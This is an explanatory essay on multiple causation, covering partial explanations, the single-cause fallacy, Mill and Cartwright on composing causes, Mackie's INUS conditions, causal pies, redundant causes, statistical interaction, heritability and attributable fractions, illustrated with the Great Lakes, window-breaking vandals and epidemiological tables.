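# Explaining effects that have several causes: partial explanations, simplification, and how to judge explanations of AI model output

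## What it means for several mechanisms to produce one effect

Most effects that people try to explain have more than one cause. Several processes may work at the same time, or one may create the conditions for another, and an explanation that names only one of them can be accurate but still mislead. The study of multiple causation covers how such causes combine, whether it is possible to determine how much each contributed, and when an explanation may leave some of them out. Philosophers have written about these questions since at least the nineteenth century, and geologists, epidemiologists and psychologists have encountered them in their own work.

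In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the American geologist T. C. Chamberlin used the basins of North America's Great Lakes as an example. Geologists had several theories of how the basins formed. One held that they were old river valleys with blocked outlets, another that glaciers had filled the valleys and dug them out, and a third that the earth's crust had bent downward beneath them. Chamberlin thought that all three processes had occurred, so each theory could be "urged justly to a certain degree". He also thought that no single process was enough to explain the basins, which had formed through all three and perhaps others. He recommended considering several hypotheses from the start in order to find "the measure and the extent" of each process's part.

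The effect to be explained is the event, quantity or pattern that an explanation is about, together with the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Changing the alternative can change the explanation. *Origin and Evolution of the Great Lakes* (Larson and Schaetzl, 2001) explains why there is a basin at Lake Erie rather than a plain mainly by ice that flowed along older valleys and cut deepest where the rock was weak. It explains why Erie's floor is smooth when Lake Superior's is rugged by the soft, uniform rock under Erie.

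A mechanism is a set of parts and activities that together produce an effect, or help produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a similar minimal definition, which does not require a mechanism to work regularly or serve a purpose, so a one-time process, such as a glacier carving a valley, counts. Which parts and activities belong to a mechanism depends on the effect in question. A partial explanation correctly names some, but not all, of the causes that produced the effect. By Chamberlin's account, each of the three theories of the lakes was a partial explanation.

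### Contributing and being the whole explanation

The sentence "glaciers explain the Great Lakes" can mean that glaciers contributed to forming the lakes, or it can make the exclusive claim that glaciers are the whole explanation. Contributing claims about different causes can all be true together, but an exclusive claim for one cause contradicts any claim that another cause contributed. If three geologists each say that a different cause contributed, they can disagree only about how much. If each says that a different cause is the whole explanation, at least two of them are wrong, and all three are wrong if Chamberlin was right that several causes combined to form the lakes.

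Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, use logic to distinguish asserting one cause from ruling out another. Their main example is the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. Let h₁ be the hypothesis that the impact of a large body from space was a cause, and h₂ the hypothesis that massive volcanic eruptions were a cause. Someone who asserts only h₁ takes no position on h₂, because h₁ is equivalent to "h₁, and either h₂ or not h₂". To rule out the eruptions as a cause, they would have to assert "h₁ and not h₂", which adds a claim about the eruptions just as "h₁ and h₂" does.

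A claim that only one cause was at work therefore needs separate evidence against the others. Geologists who favoured the impact could point to unusual amounts of the metal iridium in deep-sea limestones, the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, and debris deposits that vary with distance from the crater. This evidence supports h₁, but to conclude "not h₂" they would also need some reason to think that the eruptions played no part in the extinction. Even proof that the impact was violent enough to cause the extinction by itself would not be such a reason, because the eruptions could still have contributed.

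The fallacy of the single cause is to infer that A alone explains E from the premise that A contributed to E. The conclusion can be false even when the premise is well established. Chamberlin observed that once people find that some cause was present, they tend to be satisfied and fail to see that it is "but one factor, and perchance a minor factor". He noticed that young students would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes than estimate how much each of three or more causes contributed.

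In *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) later reported experiments with a similar result. People who learned that one cause was involved became less inclined to believe that another was too. Shaklee and Fischhoff claimed only some support for their proposal that people analyse a situation until they have a minimal set of causes sufficient for the effect, and then ignore or dismiss the rest. The tendency weakened when subjects were more motivated and had to confront their own discounting, which suggests that people discount causes to save effort more than because they can't think of several at once.

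It can be rational, though, to believe less in one cause after learning of another. In *When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another*, Morris and Larrick used probability to work out when. They found that most causal structures call for some loss of belief, though the amount varies, and that some call for none. Suppose that it rains on one night in ten, that a sprinkler runs on one night in ten regardless of the weather, that either one always wets the lawn, and that nothing else does. The chance of a wet lawn is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and the chance that it rained, given a wet lawn, is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If we then learn that the sprinkler ran, the chance of rain falls back to 10%. It is rational to lower our belief that far, but a fallacy to lower it to zero. By contrast, if an effect needs two causes together, as a lamp needs both a bulb and a current to light, anyone who sees the effect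 can be sure of both, so learning about one gives no reason to doubt the other.

The wording of an explanation often leaves unclear which claim the speaker is making, so listeners have to infer it. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Inference From Explanation*, studied what people infer from sentences of the form "E because C". In their opening example, Suzy must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school, and she says she got in because she passed anatomy. A listener who knows the rule would naturally infer that anatomy was the test she had been likely to fail, not that physiology didn't matter. In one of their experiments, participants knew only how normal or unusual the named cause was, and they used the explanation to infer the causal structure. So the same sentence may inform one listener and mislead another, depending on what each already knows. For example, Larson and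 Schaetzl's abstract describes the Great Lakes as "a product of glacial scour", while the body of their review also cites the valleys and the weak rock. The abstract's description is true if it means that scour contributed, but someone who read only the abstract could easily think scour was the sole cause.

### Four situations that look alike

People say that an effect "has several causes" in at least four situations, and it is easy to slide between them.

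Several causes may act together in one case. *The causal pie model* takes an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, in which a light at home needs a bulb, a wire, a switch that is on, a power grid and a source of power. If any one of them is missing, the room is dark, so each is fully a cause of the light, and counting each as 100% gives a total of 500%. The Great Lakes are another example, although the arithmetic looks different, because ice and rivers each seem to have removed some of the rock. John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, wrote of causes that produce "different portions of an effect".

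Sometimes each of several causes is enough to produce an effect on its own. If rain fell and the sprinkler ran on the same night, either would have left the lawn wet. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, quote the philosopher David Lewis's definition of such redundant causes, in which both occur, either alone would have produced the effect, and the effect would not have happened without at least one of them. Removing one cause would leave the lawn just as wet. Gatto and Campbell warn that, for this reason, redundancy can make a true cause of a disease appear not to be a cause.

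Different causes may produce the same kind of effect in different cases. An *Educational note* on types of causes in epidemiology gives the example of a younger woman whose heart attack may come from smoking together with oral contraceptives, and an older man whose heart attack may come from a set of causes that includes neither. Mill called this the plurality of causes, observing that many things can produce motion and many can produce death, and he distinguished it from the mixing of several causes in a single effect. Plurality applies to heart attacks or deaths in general, so it does not imply that any particular heart attack had more than one set of causes. Similarly, "smoking causes heart attacks" does not imply that smoking contributed to the older man's.

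Joint action and plurality often occur in the same subject, and the philosopher J. L. Mackie defined "cause" to cover both. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that a cause, in his sense, is part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the effect. The part is not enough by itself, but the set would not be enough without it, and other sets could also produce the effect. Overcrowding can be such a cause of tuberculosis. It cannot give anyone the disease without the bacterium, and people who live in uncrowded homes can develop the disease through other sets of conditions, all of which include the bacterium.

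Finally, two explanations may describe the same process at different levels. We can say that the earth stays warm because its atmosphere traps heat, or because molecules of carbon dioxide and other gases absorb infrared radiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a process that produces an effect from the parts and activities that underlie it. In this example, absorption by the gases is how the atmosphere traps heat, so treating the two as separate causes would count the same warming twice.

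The claim that two explanations are both right is hard to assess without knowing which of three situations it describes. If the causes acted together, each explanation omits something the other includes. If the explanations differ only in level, a complete lower-level account already includes the process that the higher-level one describes. If the effect has different causes in different cases, both explanations may be right about that kind of effect, but only one fits the case at hand.

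### How an explanation can still be wrong

Even if no single theory of the Great Lakes is the true one, some may be better than others. Chamberlin expected that some of an investigator's hypotheses would "die before maturity" and that several might survive.

A recent dispute about the same lakes is over whether one proposed cause existed at all. In *Revealing the Cape Verde Hotspot Track Across the Great Lakes*, Tao and colleagues (2025) proposed that a hotspot, a plume of hot material rising from the earth's mantle, helped to form the lakes. They studied how earthquake waves travel through the rock under the eastern Great Lakes and parts of Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interpreted the pattern as a trace of the plume that now lies under the Cape Verde islands. They placed that plume beneath the lakes between 300 and 200 million years ago. They argued that it probably thinned the earth's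 rigid outer layer, which left the low ground that the lakes needed to form in the glacial era.

This claim was that the hotspot contributed to the formation of the Great Lakes. Adams went further in *UH Scientist Changing Views on Great Lakes Formation*, a University of Houston news release, and wrote that the hotspot "may have been the main culprit". That wording allows for other causes, but the release mentions the ice age only as what people used to think formed the lakes.

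Peace, Koptev and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on "Revealing the Cape Verde Hotspot Track Across the Great Lakes"*, rejected the hotspot explanation altogether. They argued that geological structures older than the proposed plume, such as the Michigan Basin, probably controlled where the lakes formed, and that the seismic signal could have other sources, such as differences in rock composition. They also argued that reconstructed hotspot tracks run across most of North America, depending on the model of past plate movements used, so a match with one of them is weak evidence. Li, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Comment by Peace et al.*, defended the match. They also pointed out that their critics agreed with them about glacial scouring and disputed only what the hotspot had added.

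The objection that older structures guided the ice does not show that the plume added nothing, and treating it as if it did would repeat the fallacy of the single cause. The objections about the seismic signal and the tracks are stronger because they challenge the evidence that this plume was ever there and left a mark. If they hold, an account of the lakes that includes the hotspot is worse than one that leaves it out, even though it includes more causes. Glass and Schupbach's theory of explanation requires that adding an irrelevant hypothesis make an explanation worse. In their example, general relativity explains why light bends near the sun, and the added hypothesis is that Covid-19 came from a laboratory leak. The addition explains nothing more about the light and gives the whole account one more way to be false.

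An explanation can also name only real causes but get their weights wrong. Larson and Schaetzl's account of how the basins originated gives no general role to the downward bending of the crust, one of Chamberlin's three agencies. The closest it comes is an ancient structural basin in the bedrock, along which Lake Superior lies. The amount the ice dug also varied from lake to lake. Superior's floor is more than 397 metres below the lake's rocky outlet at Sault Ste. Marie, while Erie's is 64 metres below its outlet near Niagara Falls. These depths don't show exactly how much the ice dug, because sediment has settled on both floors and is more than 250 metres thick in parts of Superior. But a geologist who gave the ice the same weight in both basins would be wrong about at least one of them.

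## How causes combine: addition, interaction and redundancy

To work out how much of a lake basin's depth is due to ice and how much to rivers, a geologist must first know how their effects combine. If each had removed its own layer of rock, the total depth would be the sum of the two. But the ice flowed along valleys that rivers had already cut, and it may have dug deeper there than it would have on level ground. If so, some of the depth exists only because both were at work.

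### Mill on adding causes

Mill, in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*, treated this difference as one of the most basic in nature. Causes "compose", in his sense, when their joint effect is the sum of the effects they would have had separately. His model was two forces that push one body at the same time. Suppose that a particle with a mass of one kilogram is at rest. A force of 3 newtons towards the north would move it 6 metres north in two seconds, and a force of 4 newtons towards the east would move it 8 metres east. If both act together for two seconds, the particle ends up 6 metres north and 8 metres east of where it began. That is 10 metres along the diagonal rather than 14, because the effects have directions as well as sizes, but neither force has taken anything from the other. (Mill added that the particle would reach the same point if the forces acted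 one after the other. This is true only if something stops it in between, since otherwise it would go on drifting north while the second force pushed it east.)

Opposing causes also add together. If a stream fills a reservoir exactly as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays constant, although both are running at their full rate. Mill counted this as a sum with a negative term. An effect of zero is therefore poor evidence that no causes were at work.

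Mill found that causes combine differently in chemistry. Hydrogen and oxygen form water, whose properties are not the sum of theirs, and chemists in his day could find out what a new combination would do only by trying it. He called the laws that govern such combinations "heteropathic". Additivity can also fail when a single cause increases. Some heat makes a body expand, but twice as much may melt it, and three times as much may decompose it.

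Mill regarded addition as the general rule and non-additive (heteropathic) cases as exceptions, partly because the same combination can be additive for one effect but not for another. For example, the weight of water is the sum of the weights of the hydrogen and oxygen in it. Mill also hoped that chemists would eventually be able to predict the properties of compounds from those of their elements. A joint effect can be predictable without being additive, and chemists can now use quantum mechanics to make such predictions in many cases, even though the properties they predict are not sums.

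### Whether the separate effects are real

Mill assumed that each force still has its own effect when another acts beside it. Cartwright, in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, denied this. Her example is a pair of bodies that have both mass and electric charge. The law of gravitation gives the force between them as Gmm′/r², where m and m′ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Coulomb's law gives a similar expression with charges in place of masses. Each law is false of this pair if it is read as describing the actual force between the bodies, because that force matches neither formula. The error can be large. In a hydrogen atom, the electric attraction between the electron and the proton is about 10³⁹ times as strong as gravity, so the law of gravitation gives a force that is far too small.

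Cartwright agreed that adding the condition that no other force is acting makes the law true, but she objected that it also makes the law irrelevant wherever another force does act, which includes most of the cases people want to explain. She concluded that truth and explanatory power conflict, because physicists explaining a joint effect need a law that has the same form in combination as it has alone, while a true description of that effect has to differ from what either cause would do alone.

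She also rejected Mill's picture of the particle. A particle that travels north-east the whole way never moves due north, so she saw no sense in which a northward motion is part of its path. If two people pull a body equally hard in opposite directions, it doesn't move, yet on Mill's account it has moved both left and right. Her most difficult case for Mill is the carbon atom. If only the electric forces acted, its ground state would have three energy levels. The spin of the electrons splits the lowest of these into three new levels, so the atom has five, and none of the new levels is the same as the one that split. The actual effect therefore doesn't contain the effect that the electric forces would have had alone.

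Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, replied that a law such as Newton's law of gravitation describes the force that one body exerts on another, not how bodies end up moving. Spurrett drew on the philosopher Lewis Creary, who had separated laws of causal influence, which give the forces present, from laws of causal action, which give the result when those forces act singly or together. On this view, the gravitational and electric forces are both real, both laws are true, and the particle's actual path is consistent with both.

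Cartwright replied to Creary that general laws of action are rare outside mechanics. When a liquid's temperature and concentration are both uneven, for example, each unevenness can drive a flow, and physicists handle the combination with a correction factor made for that case. She also suspected that, in many fields, the intermediate "influences" would be inventions that stand in for effects nobody can find. She would accept them only where experiments had shown what they do.

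There is evidence of that kind for forces, at least. In *The Composition of Forces*, Massin points out that people can feel component forces as pressure and measure them with instruments, and that forces which fail to move a body put it under stress. The rope in a tied tug-of-war, for example, is still but taut. Many philosophers have accepted either the component forces or their resultant, the single force they add up to, but not both, because they worried that if both were real and distinct, every acceleration would have two sufficient causes. Massin's solution is that the resultant is the part of the component forces that nothing counteracts. If Tybalt pushes Romeo towards a cliff with a force of 20 newtons and Juliet pulls him back with 10, the resultant is the 10 newtons of Tybalt's push that Juliet doesn't cancel.

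Cartwright's demand for evidence is still reasonable in other cases, and researchers can sometimes meet it there too. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, borrowed the idea of component and net forces to describe how birth control pills affect thrombosis, the formation of blood clots. The pills could cause clots directly, but they also prevented pregnancy, which is a considerable risk factor for clots. Among fertile, sexually active non-smokers under 35 who were otherwise at low risk, the net effect was protective. A woman in this group who refused the pill for fear of thrombosis would have raised her risk. Even so, a manufacturer could not reasonably have refused a request for a safer pill on the grounds that the existing one already prevented thrombosis. Manufacturers later largely removed the direct effect while the pills went on preventing pregnancy, which shows that the direct effect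 was real and not just an accounting device.

### Measuring an interaction

When separate effects can be measured, it is possible to calculate how far a joint effect departs from their sum. Let A and B be two causes that can each be present or absent, and suppose that the outcome takes these values:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 10 | 30 |
| **A present** | 20 | 70 |

The outcome is 10 with neither cause. A alone raises it by 10 and B alone raises it by 20, so if the causes composed in Mill's sense, both together would raise it by 30, to 40. They actually raise it by 60, to 70. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, which here is 60 − 30 = 30. It can also be calculated straight from the four cells:

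interaction = (both) − (A alone) − (B alone) + (neither) = 70 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 30

The same 30 appears if we look at one cause at a time. A adds 10 when B is absent and 40 when B is present, while B adds 20 without A and 50 with it. Each cause adds 30 more when the other is present, which is why the extra 30 is hard to credit to either one.

Whether two causes interact can depend on the scale. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years: 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink and 12 for those who do both. By subtraction, smoking adds 3, drinking adds 2 and the two together add 11, so the interaction is 11 − (3 + 2) = 6. By division, smoking multiplies the rate by 4, drinking multiplies it by 3 and the two together multiply it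 by 12, which is exactly 4 × 3, so an epidemiologist who worked with ratios could report no interaction. Interaction here always means a departure from addition, the scale on which the difference is a number of cases.

Interactions can also be negative. The next table has an outcome that either cause is enough to produce, such as the wet lawn in the sprinkler example:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
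| **A absent** | 0 | 1 |
| **A present** | 1 | 1 |

The outcome is 1 with A alone, B alone or both, and 0 with neither, so adding A changes nothing once B is present. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Suppose the numbers in the first table count how many of the same hundred people would fall ill under each condition, and that neither cause ever protects anyone. Someone who would fall ill only if exposed to both causes adds 1 only to the "both" cell, which raises the interaction by 1. Someone for whom either exposure would be enough adds 1 to three cells, which lowers the interaction by 1, as in the lawn table. Everyone else leaves it unchanged. The interaction is therefore the number of people who need both causes to fall ill minus the number for whom either is enough. If it is 30, at least 30 of the hundred need both. If it is zero, the two groups are the same size, so some people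 may still need both.

### Sets of conditions and causal pies

A table with two causes assumes that everything else the outcome needs is present. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, included those other conditions by defining a cause as part of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. Overcrowding, for example, can be part of such a set for tuberculosis. In Mackie's own example, experts conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire. They can't mean that the short-circuit was necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. They also can't mean that it was sufficient, since the fire needed inflammable material nearby and a sprinkler in the right place would have prevented it.

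The short-circuit, the inflammable material and the absence of a sprinkler were together enough for the fire. The material and the missing sprinkler would not have started a fire by themselves, and other sets of conditions, such as one that includes the oil stove, would also have been enough. The short-circuit is thus an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*, and Mackie called it an INUS condition, after the initials. If A stands for the short-circuit, X for the rest of its set and Y for all the other sufficient sets, then there is a fire if and only if (A and X) or Y.

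According to Mackie, people who say that A caused the fire usually also imply that A occurred, that the rest of its set (X) was present, and that no sufficient set without A was present. The experts use the last claim to rule out the oil stove as a rival to the short-circuit. They don't rule out the inflammable material, which belongs to the same set as the short-circuit and satisfies the definition just as well. They also don't need to know everything in X, which Mackie compared to knowing that someone is at the door without knowing who.

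Rothman introduced a very similar model to epidemiology in 1976, as the *Educational note* recounts. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient set of conditions as a pie with one slice per condition, and the disease begins when a pie is complete. The conditions can arise years apart. In an example from Rothman and Greenland, a head injury permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are slices of one pie, perhaps along with the shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail. In Rothman and Greenland's terms, all the slices of a pie interact with one another.

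A factor can belong to several pies. Gatto and Campbell give an example of a disease with five: E and U₁; U₂ and U₃; U₁ and U₄; U₅ alone; and U₆ and the absence of E. U₁ is in two of these pies, so removing it would stop both from causing the disease. E is in one pie and its absence is in another, so exposure to E can cause the disease in one person and prevent it in someone else.

A person who has E, U₁ and U₄ but none of the other factors has two complete pies, which share the slice U₁. Removing E or U₄ alone would leave this person ill, but removing U₁ would prevent the disease. Mackie gives a cricket example with the same structure. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman gets injured, so he doesn't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. The loss of his batting and the dropped catch were each enough to lose the match, but the injury caused both, and without it the team would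 have won.

The pies also show why a cause's strength can vary between populations. Rothman and Greenland point out that the size of a factor's effect in a population depends on how common its partners are. In the first table above, A adds 10 without B and 40 with it. A therefore raises the outcome by 25 on average in a population where B is present in half of all cases, and by 37 where B is present in nine cases out of ten, even though A works the same way in both.

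### Redundancy and backups

When one person has two complete pies, the causes are redundant. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer gives a simpler example, in which two vandals throw rocks that hit a window at the same instant, and either rock alone would have shattered it. If the first rock instead arrives early and the second flies through the empty frame, the case is one of pre-emption, because only the first rock broke the window and the second was a backup.

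The table for the lawn fits both versions of the window example. The window stays whole if nobody throws and breaks if one or both vandals throw. Someone who knew only the outcome under each of the four conditions could not tell whether, when both threw, the rocks broke the window together or one broke it alone. To find out, they would have to trace what each rock did.

Asking "would it have happened anyway?" fails as a test of causation when either of two causes would have been enough. If two people each throw a rock hard enough to break a window and the rocks arrive together, removing just one would not have saved the window, so by this test neither throw was a cause. If the first rock arrives early and breaks the window, the second would have broken it anyway, so by this test the first throw was not a cause, even though it broke the window. The test shows whether removing a throw changes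 the outcome, which is a different question from what broke the window. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of epidemiological methods, distinguishes models that answer "what if?" from models that answer "why does it happen?", and asking what would have happened without the first rock is a "what if?" question.

One way to fix the test is to include timing. Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause of a case of disease if, without it, the disease would have occurred later or not at all. This works for the early rock, since the window would have lasted a moment longer without it. It doesn't work for a case that Mackie took from the philosopher Michael Scriven. By four o'clock a man's condition guarantees that he will have a stroke at 4:55 and die of it at five. At 4:50 he has an unrelated heart attack, which kills him at five. Without the heart attack he would have died at the same minute.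 Mackie could still count the heart attack as the cause if it prevented the stroke, because the other sufficient set would then be missing a part, and only the set containing the heart attack would be complete.

Another defence is to describe the effect more precisely. The philosopher Martin Bunzl argued that a window hit by two rocks shatters a little differently from a window hit by one, so each rock is necessary for the exact shattering that occurred. Schaffer (2003) replied in *Overdetermining Causes* that this counts far too many things as causes. A dog baying in the distance makes a minute difference to how a murder takes place, but it isn't a cause of the murder.

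### Whether each redundant cause is a cause

If the rocks do arrive together, we can say either that each throw was a cause of the window breaking or that only the pair was. Mackie's analysis supports the second answer, since two sufficient sets were complete and neither throw was in both. He thought this matched people's ordinary hesitation about such cases, and that they were free to extend the word "cause" to cover them.

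Schaffer argued that each throw is a cause in its own right. One of his arguments is that each throw serves the purposes for which people identify causes. Someone who knew about either throw could have predicted the broken window, or explained it afterwards. A harder throw would have broken the glass more violently. And a judge would be unlikely to excuse a vandal because someone else had thrown a rock too. The philosopher D. H. Mellor had objected that neither throw makes the breakage more probable, since the other rock is already certain to cause it. Schaffer replied that undoubted causes can also fail to make their effects more probable. For example, a weak but determined vandal may throw first and so deter a stronger, more hesitant one. His throw lowers the chance that the window will break, but it is still the cause if the window does break.

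The argument from complete processes seems stronger. Each rock leaves a hand, crosses the air and strikes the glass with enough force to break it. In pre-emption, this complete process distinguishes the rock that broke the window from the one that flew through the empty frame. If that is why we call the early rock a cause, we need a further reason to deny that two rocks that both complete the process are causes. That reason can't be that the window's breaking didn't depend on either rock, because in pre-emption it didn't depend on the early rock either.

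Schaffer also pressed those who treat the pair of throws as the cause to say what each throw did. If each did nothing, then the window was broken by two rocks that did nothing. If each supplied part of the force, that part was enough to shatter the glass, and it is hard to see what else a cause would have to do. He granted that people sometimes prefer to name the group, as when they say that a firing squad killed a prisoner, but he attributed this to the topic of conversation.

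Schaffer's case is less secure when no object, such as a rock or bullet, travels from the cause to the effect. The wicket-keeper's missing innings and the dropped catch were each enough to lose the match, but an innings that nobody played transfers no energy. Schaffer allowed for a broader idea of a process, as a sequence of events that follows from laws, but this may not cover absences either.

Hitchcock lists redundancy of this kind among the examples in his case against the idea that there is a single causal relation for philosophers to discover. In his view, once people agree on what depended on what and which processes ran to completion, a dispute over what "really" caused the effect adds nothing to their understanding or to their grounds for blame. That is persuasive about the word "cause", but the facts he takes as settled include both a cause's contribution, which is what it put into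 producing the effect, and the difference it made, which is how much would have changed without it. The test of what would have happened anyway does not separate the two. Schaffer mentions a roof on ten columns, any five of which could hold it up. Removing any one column would leave the roof in place, although that column had been carrying part of the load.

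## Whether an effect can be divided among its causes

An engineer could measure how much of the load each column under Schaffer's roof carries, so it makes sense to ask what share of it one column carries. Other effects are harder to divide. A plant's height depends on both water and fertiliser, but nobody can say how many centimetres came from the water.

### A particle's acceleration and Jane's height

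*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) compares two questions that sound alike. One is whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and the other is whether Jane's height is due more to her genes or to her environment.

In classical physics, we answer the first question by calculating each force from its own law and adding the two to get the net force. Suppose gravity pulls the particle with 3 newtons and electricity pulls it in the same direction with 4. Gravity contributes 3 of the 7 newtons. Without gravity, the net force would fall from 7 to 4, so the difference gravity makes is also 3. Gravity's contribution therefore equals the difference it makes, at least for anyone who accepts, against Cartwright, that the component forces are real. The answer is also local, meaning it depends only on this particle and the forces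 on it, not on how other particles are moving.

The same procedure fails for Jane. Suppose she is 170 cm tall. Without genes she would not have grown at all, and the same is true without an environment, so removing either one removes all 170 cm. We could instead ask how tall she would have been with other genes, but the answer depends on which genes we choose. None of the resulting differences in height is the number of centimetres that Jane's own genes supplied, and it isn't clear that there is such a number.

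Sober built on a criticism the geneticist Richard Lewontin made in 1974. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, compared two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

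### What the analysis of variance divides

Scientists who can't divide a person's height often divide the variation in height across a population instead. The usual method is the analysis of variance. In a table with one row for each genotype and one column for each environment, it breaks down the height in each cell as follows:

cell = grand mean + row effect + column effect + interaction

The grand mean is the average height in the population. The row effect is the average height of people with that genotype minus the grand mean, and the column effect is the same difference for people in that environment. The interaction is what remains. (Lewontin's version has one more term, for measurement error and other individual deviations.) If the first two-cause table, with outcomes of 10, 20, 30 and 70, described a population with equal numbers in each cell, the 70 would break down into 32.5 +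 12.5 + 17.5 + 7.5. This interaction of 7.5 is a quarter of the 30 found earlier, because the analysis of variance measures effects from the average rather than from the case in which both causes are absent.

Sober used a table with nine cells to show what goes wrong when we apply this method to one person. Here is a version with invented heights in centimetres:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
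|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 158 | 170 | 182 |
| **Genotype 2** | 158 | 170 | 170 |
| **Genotype 3** | 158 | 182 | 182 |

Jane has genotype 2 and grew up in environment 2, so she is in the middle cell. Suppose first that she lives in a population with only genotypes 1 and 2 and environments 1 and 2, in equal numbers. Everyone from environment 1 is 158 cm tall and everyone from environment 2 is 170 cm tall, whatever their genes. Jane's height then breaks down into 164 (the grand mean) + 0 (genotype) + 6 (environment) + 0 (interaction).

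Now suppose Jane lives among people with genotypes 2 and 3 who grew up in environments 2 and 3. Everyone with genotype 2 is 170 cm tall and everyone with genotype 3 is 182 cm tall, wherever they grew up. The grand mean is 176, and Jane's height breaks down into 176 − 6 + 0 + 0. This time the environment makes no difference, although only Jane's neighbours have changed and her genes, upbringing and height are the same as before. Both analyses correctly describe how people in a population differ, but neither can be a local account of what made Jane 170 cm tall.

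The method also poorly predicts what would happen if one source of variation disappeared. With equal numbers in all nine cells, the variance in height is 96, of which the analysis assigns about 11 to genes, 75 to environment and 11 to interaction. If everyone had genotype 2, the variance would fall to 32, but if everyone had genotype 3, it would rise to 128, because that genotype responds most strongly to the environment. Lewontin criticised the psychologist Arthur Jensen for describing environmental variance as the variance that would remain if all genetic variation were removed.

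Geneticists call the genetic share of the variance "heritability". Lewontin pointed out that a trait with a heritability of 100% could still change completely after a simple change in the environment, and that heritability may reveal little about mechanisms. In his example, genes affect skin colour and employers may discriminate by skin colour, so economic success could appear heritable in an analysis of variance. He thought researchers should instead study the norm of reaction, a table or graph of how each genotype would turn out in each environment. The nine cells above are an invented example. Real norms of reaction are hard to obtain, and Lewontin considered them impossible to measure for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in a range of environments.

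Sesardic (2022), in *Heritability and Causality*, replied that critics had greatly exaggerated these difficulties. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, suggested that Lewontin and Sesardic had different concepts of genetic causation and different motivations. Their disagreement is narrower if we separate the two questions about Jane. Where there is little interaction and researchers can rule out routes such as discrimination, heritability may be good evidence about why people in one population differ, but it still wouldn't divide any one person's height among its causes.

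### When contributions can be counted

Lewontin allowed that the analysis of variance can show how genes and environment work in only one case, when their effects add perfectly, so that the gap between two genotypes is the same in every environment. Sober argued that additivity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a local answer about Jane.

Additivity isn't sufficient, because it fixes only differences. Neither of the four-cell populations above had any interaction, yet they gave opposite results for Jane. The full table of nine cells does have interactions, but the problem would remain even if height were additive everywhere. Suppose it were, and Jane's 170 cm were the sum of 90 cm for her genes and 80 cm for her environment. We could add 30 cm to the figure for every genotype and subtract 30 cm from the figure for every environment without changing any height in the table. Jane's genes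 would then account for 120 cm, and the data would fit either division equally well.

To show that additivity isn't necessary, Sober imagined that genes and environment each produced "height particles", which accumulated in the body to make up a person's height. We could then find out how much each contributed to Jane's height by counting the particles it produced. We could still do this if her genes produced more particles in a good environment than in a bad one, although the table of heights would then show an interaction. Likewise, we can count the bricks that each of Lewontin's bricklayers laid even if one man works faster when the other is there, although Lewontin said that we can assign amounts to causes only if they are "utterly independent".

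An effect can be divided among its causes when each cause produces an amount of the same thing and those amounts add up to the effect. Gravity and electricity both produce force, and the net force is the sum of the forces they produce. Jane's height could be divided this way if her genes and her environment each supplied height particles, but height particles don't exist, and her genes and environment produce nothing else that adds up to her height. A shared unit of measurement is not enough. Bricks and mortar both have volumes, but when one man mixes the mortar and another lays the bricks, they don't each produce a volume of wall.

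### Shares that exceed 100%

Even when the causes' contributions have no common unit, we can still measure how much difference each cause made. In the first two-cause table, the outcome is 70 with both causes. Without A it would be 30, a loss of 40, or 57% of the total. Without B it would be 20, a loss of 50, or 71%. The two percentages add up to about 129%.

The two losses correctly add up to 90, more than the joint effect of 60, because each is measured by removing one cause while the other is still present. The interaction of 30 occurs only when both causes are present, so removing either one eliminates it, and both losses include it. Removing both causes would prevent only 60, because once A is gone, removing B takes away only 20 more. The sum of the two losses always equals the joint effect plus the interaction, so it matches the joint effect only when the interaction is zero.

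Epidemiologists call a share of this kind an attributable fraction. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) defines it as the proportion by which a disease would be less common in a population if a risk factor had always been absent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (Lee and Wu, 2023) gives an example from the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the causes of illness and death worldwide. The fractions for deaths from oesophageal cancer were 39.1% for smoking, 31.8% for alcohol, 19.0% for a diet low in fruit, 18.6% for high body mass index and 7.3% for chewing tobacco, which add up to 115.8%.

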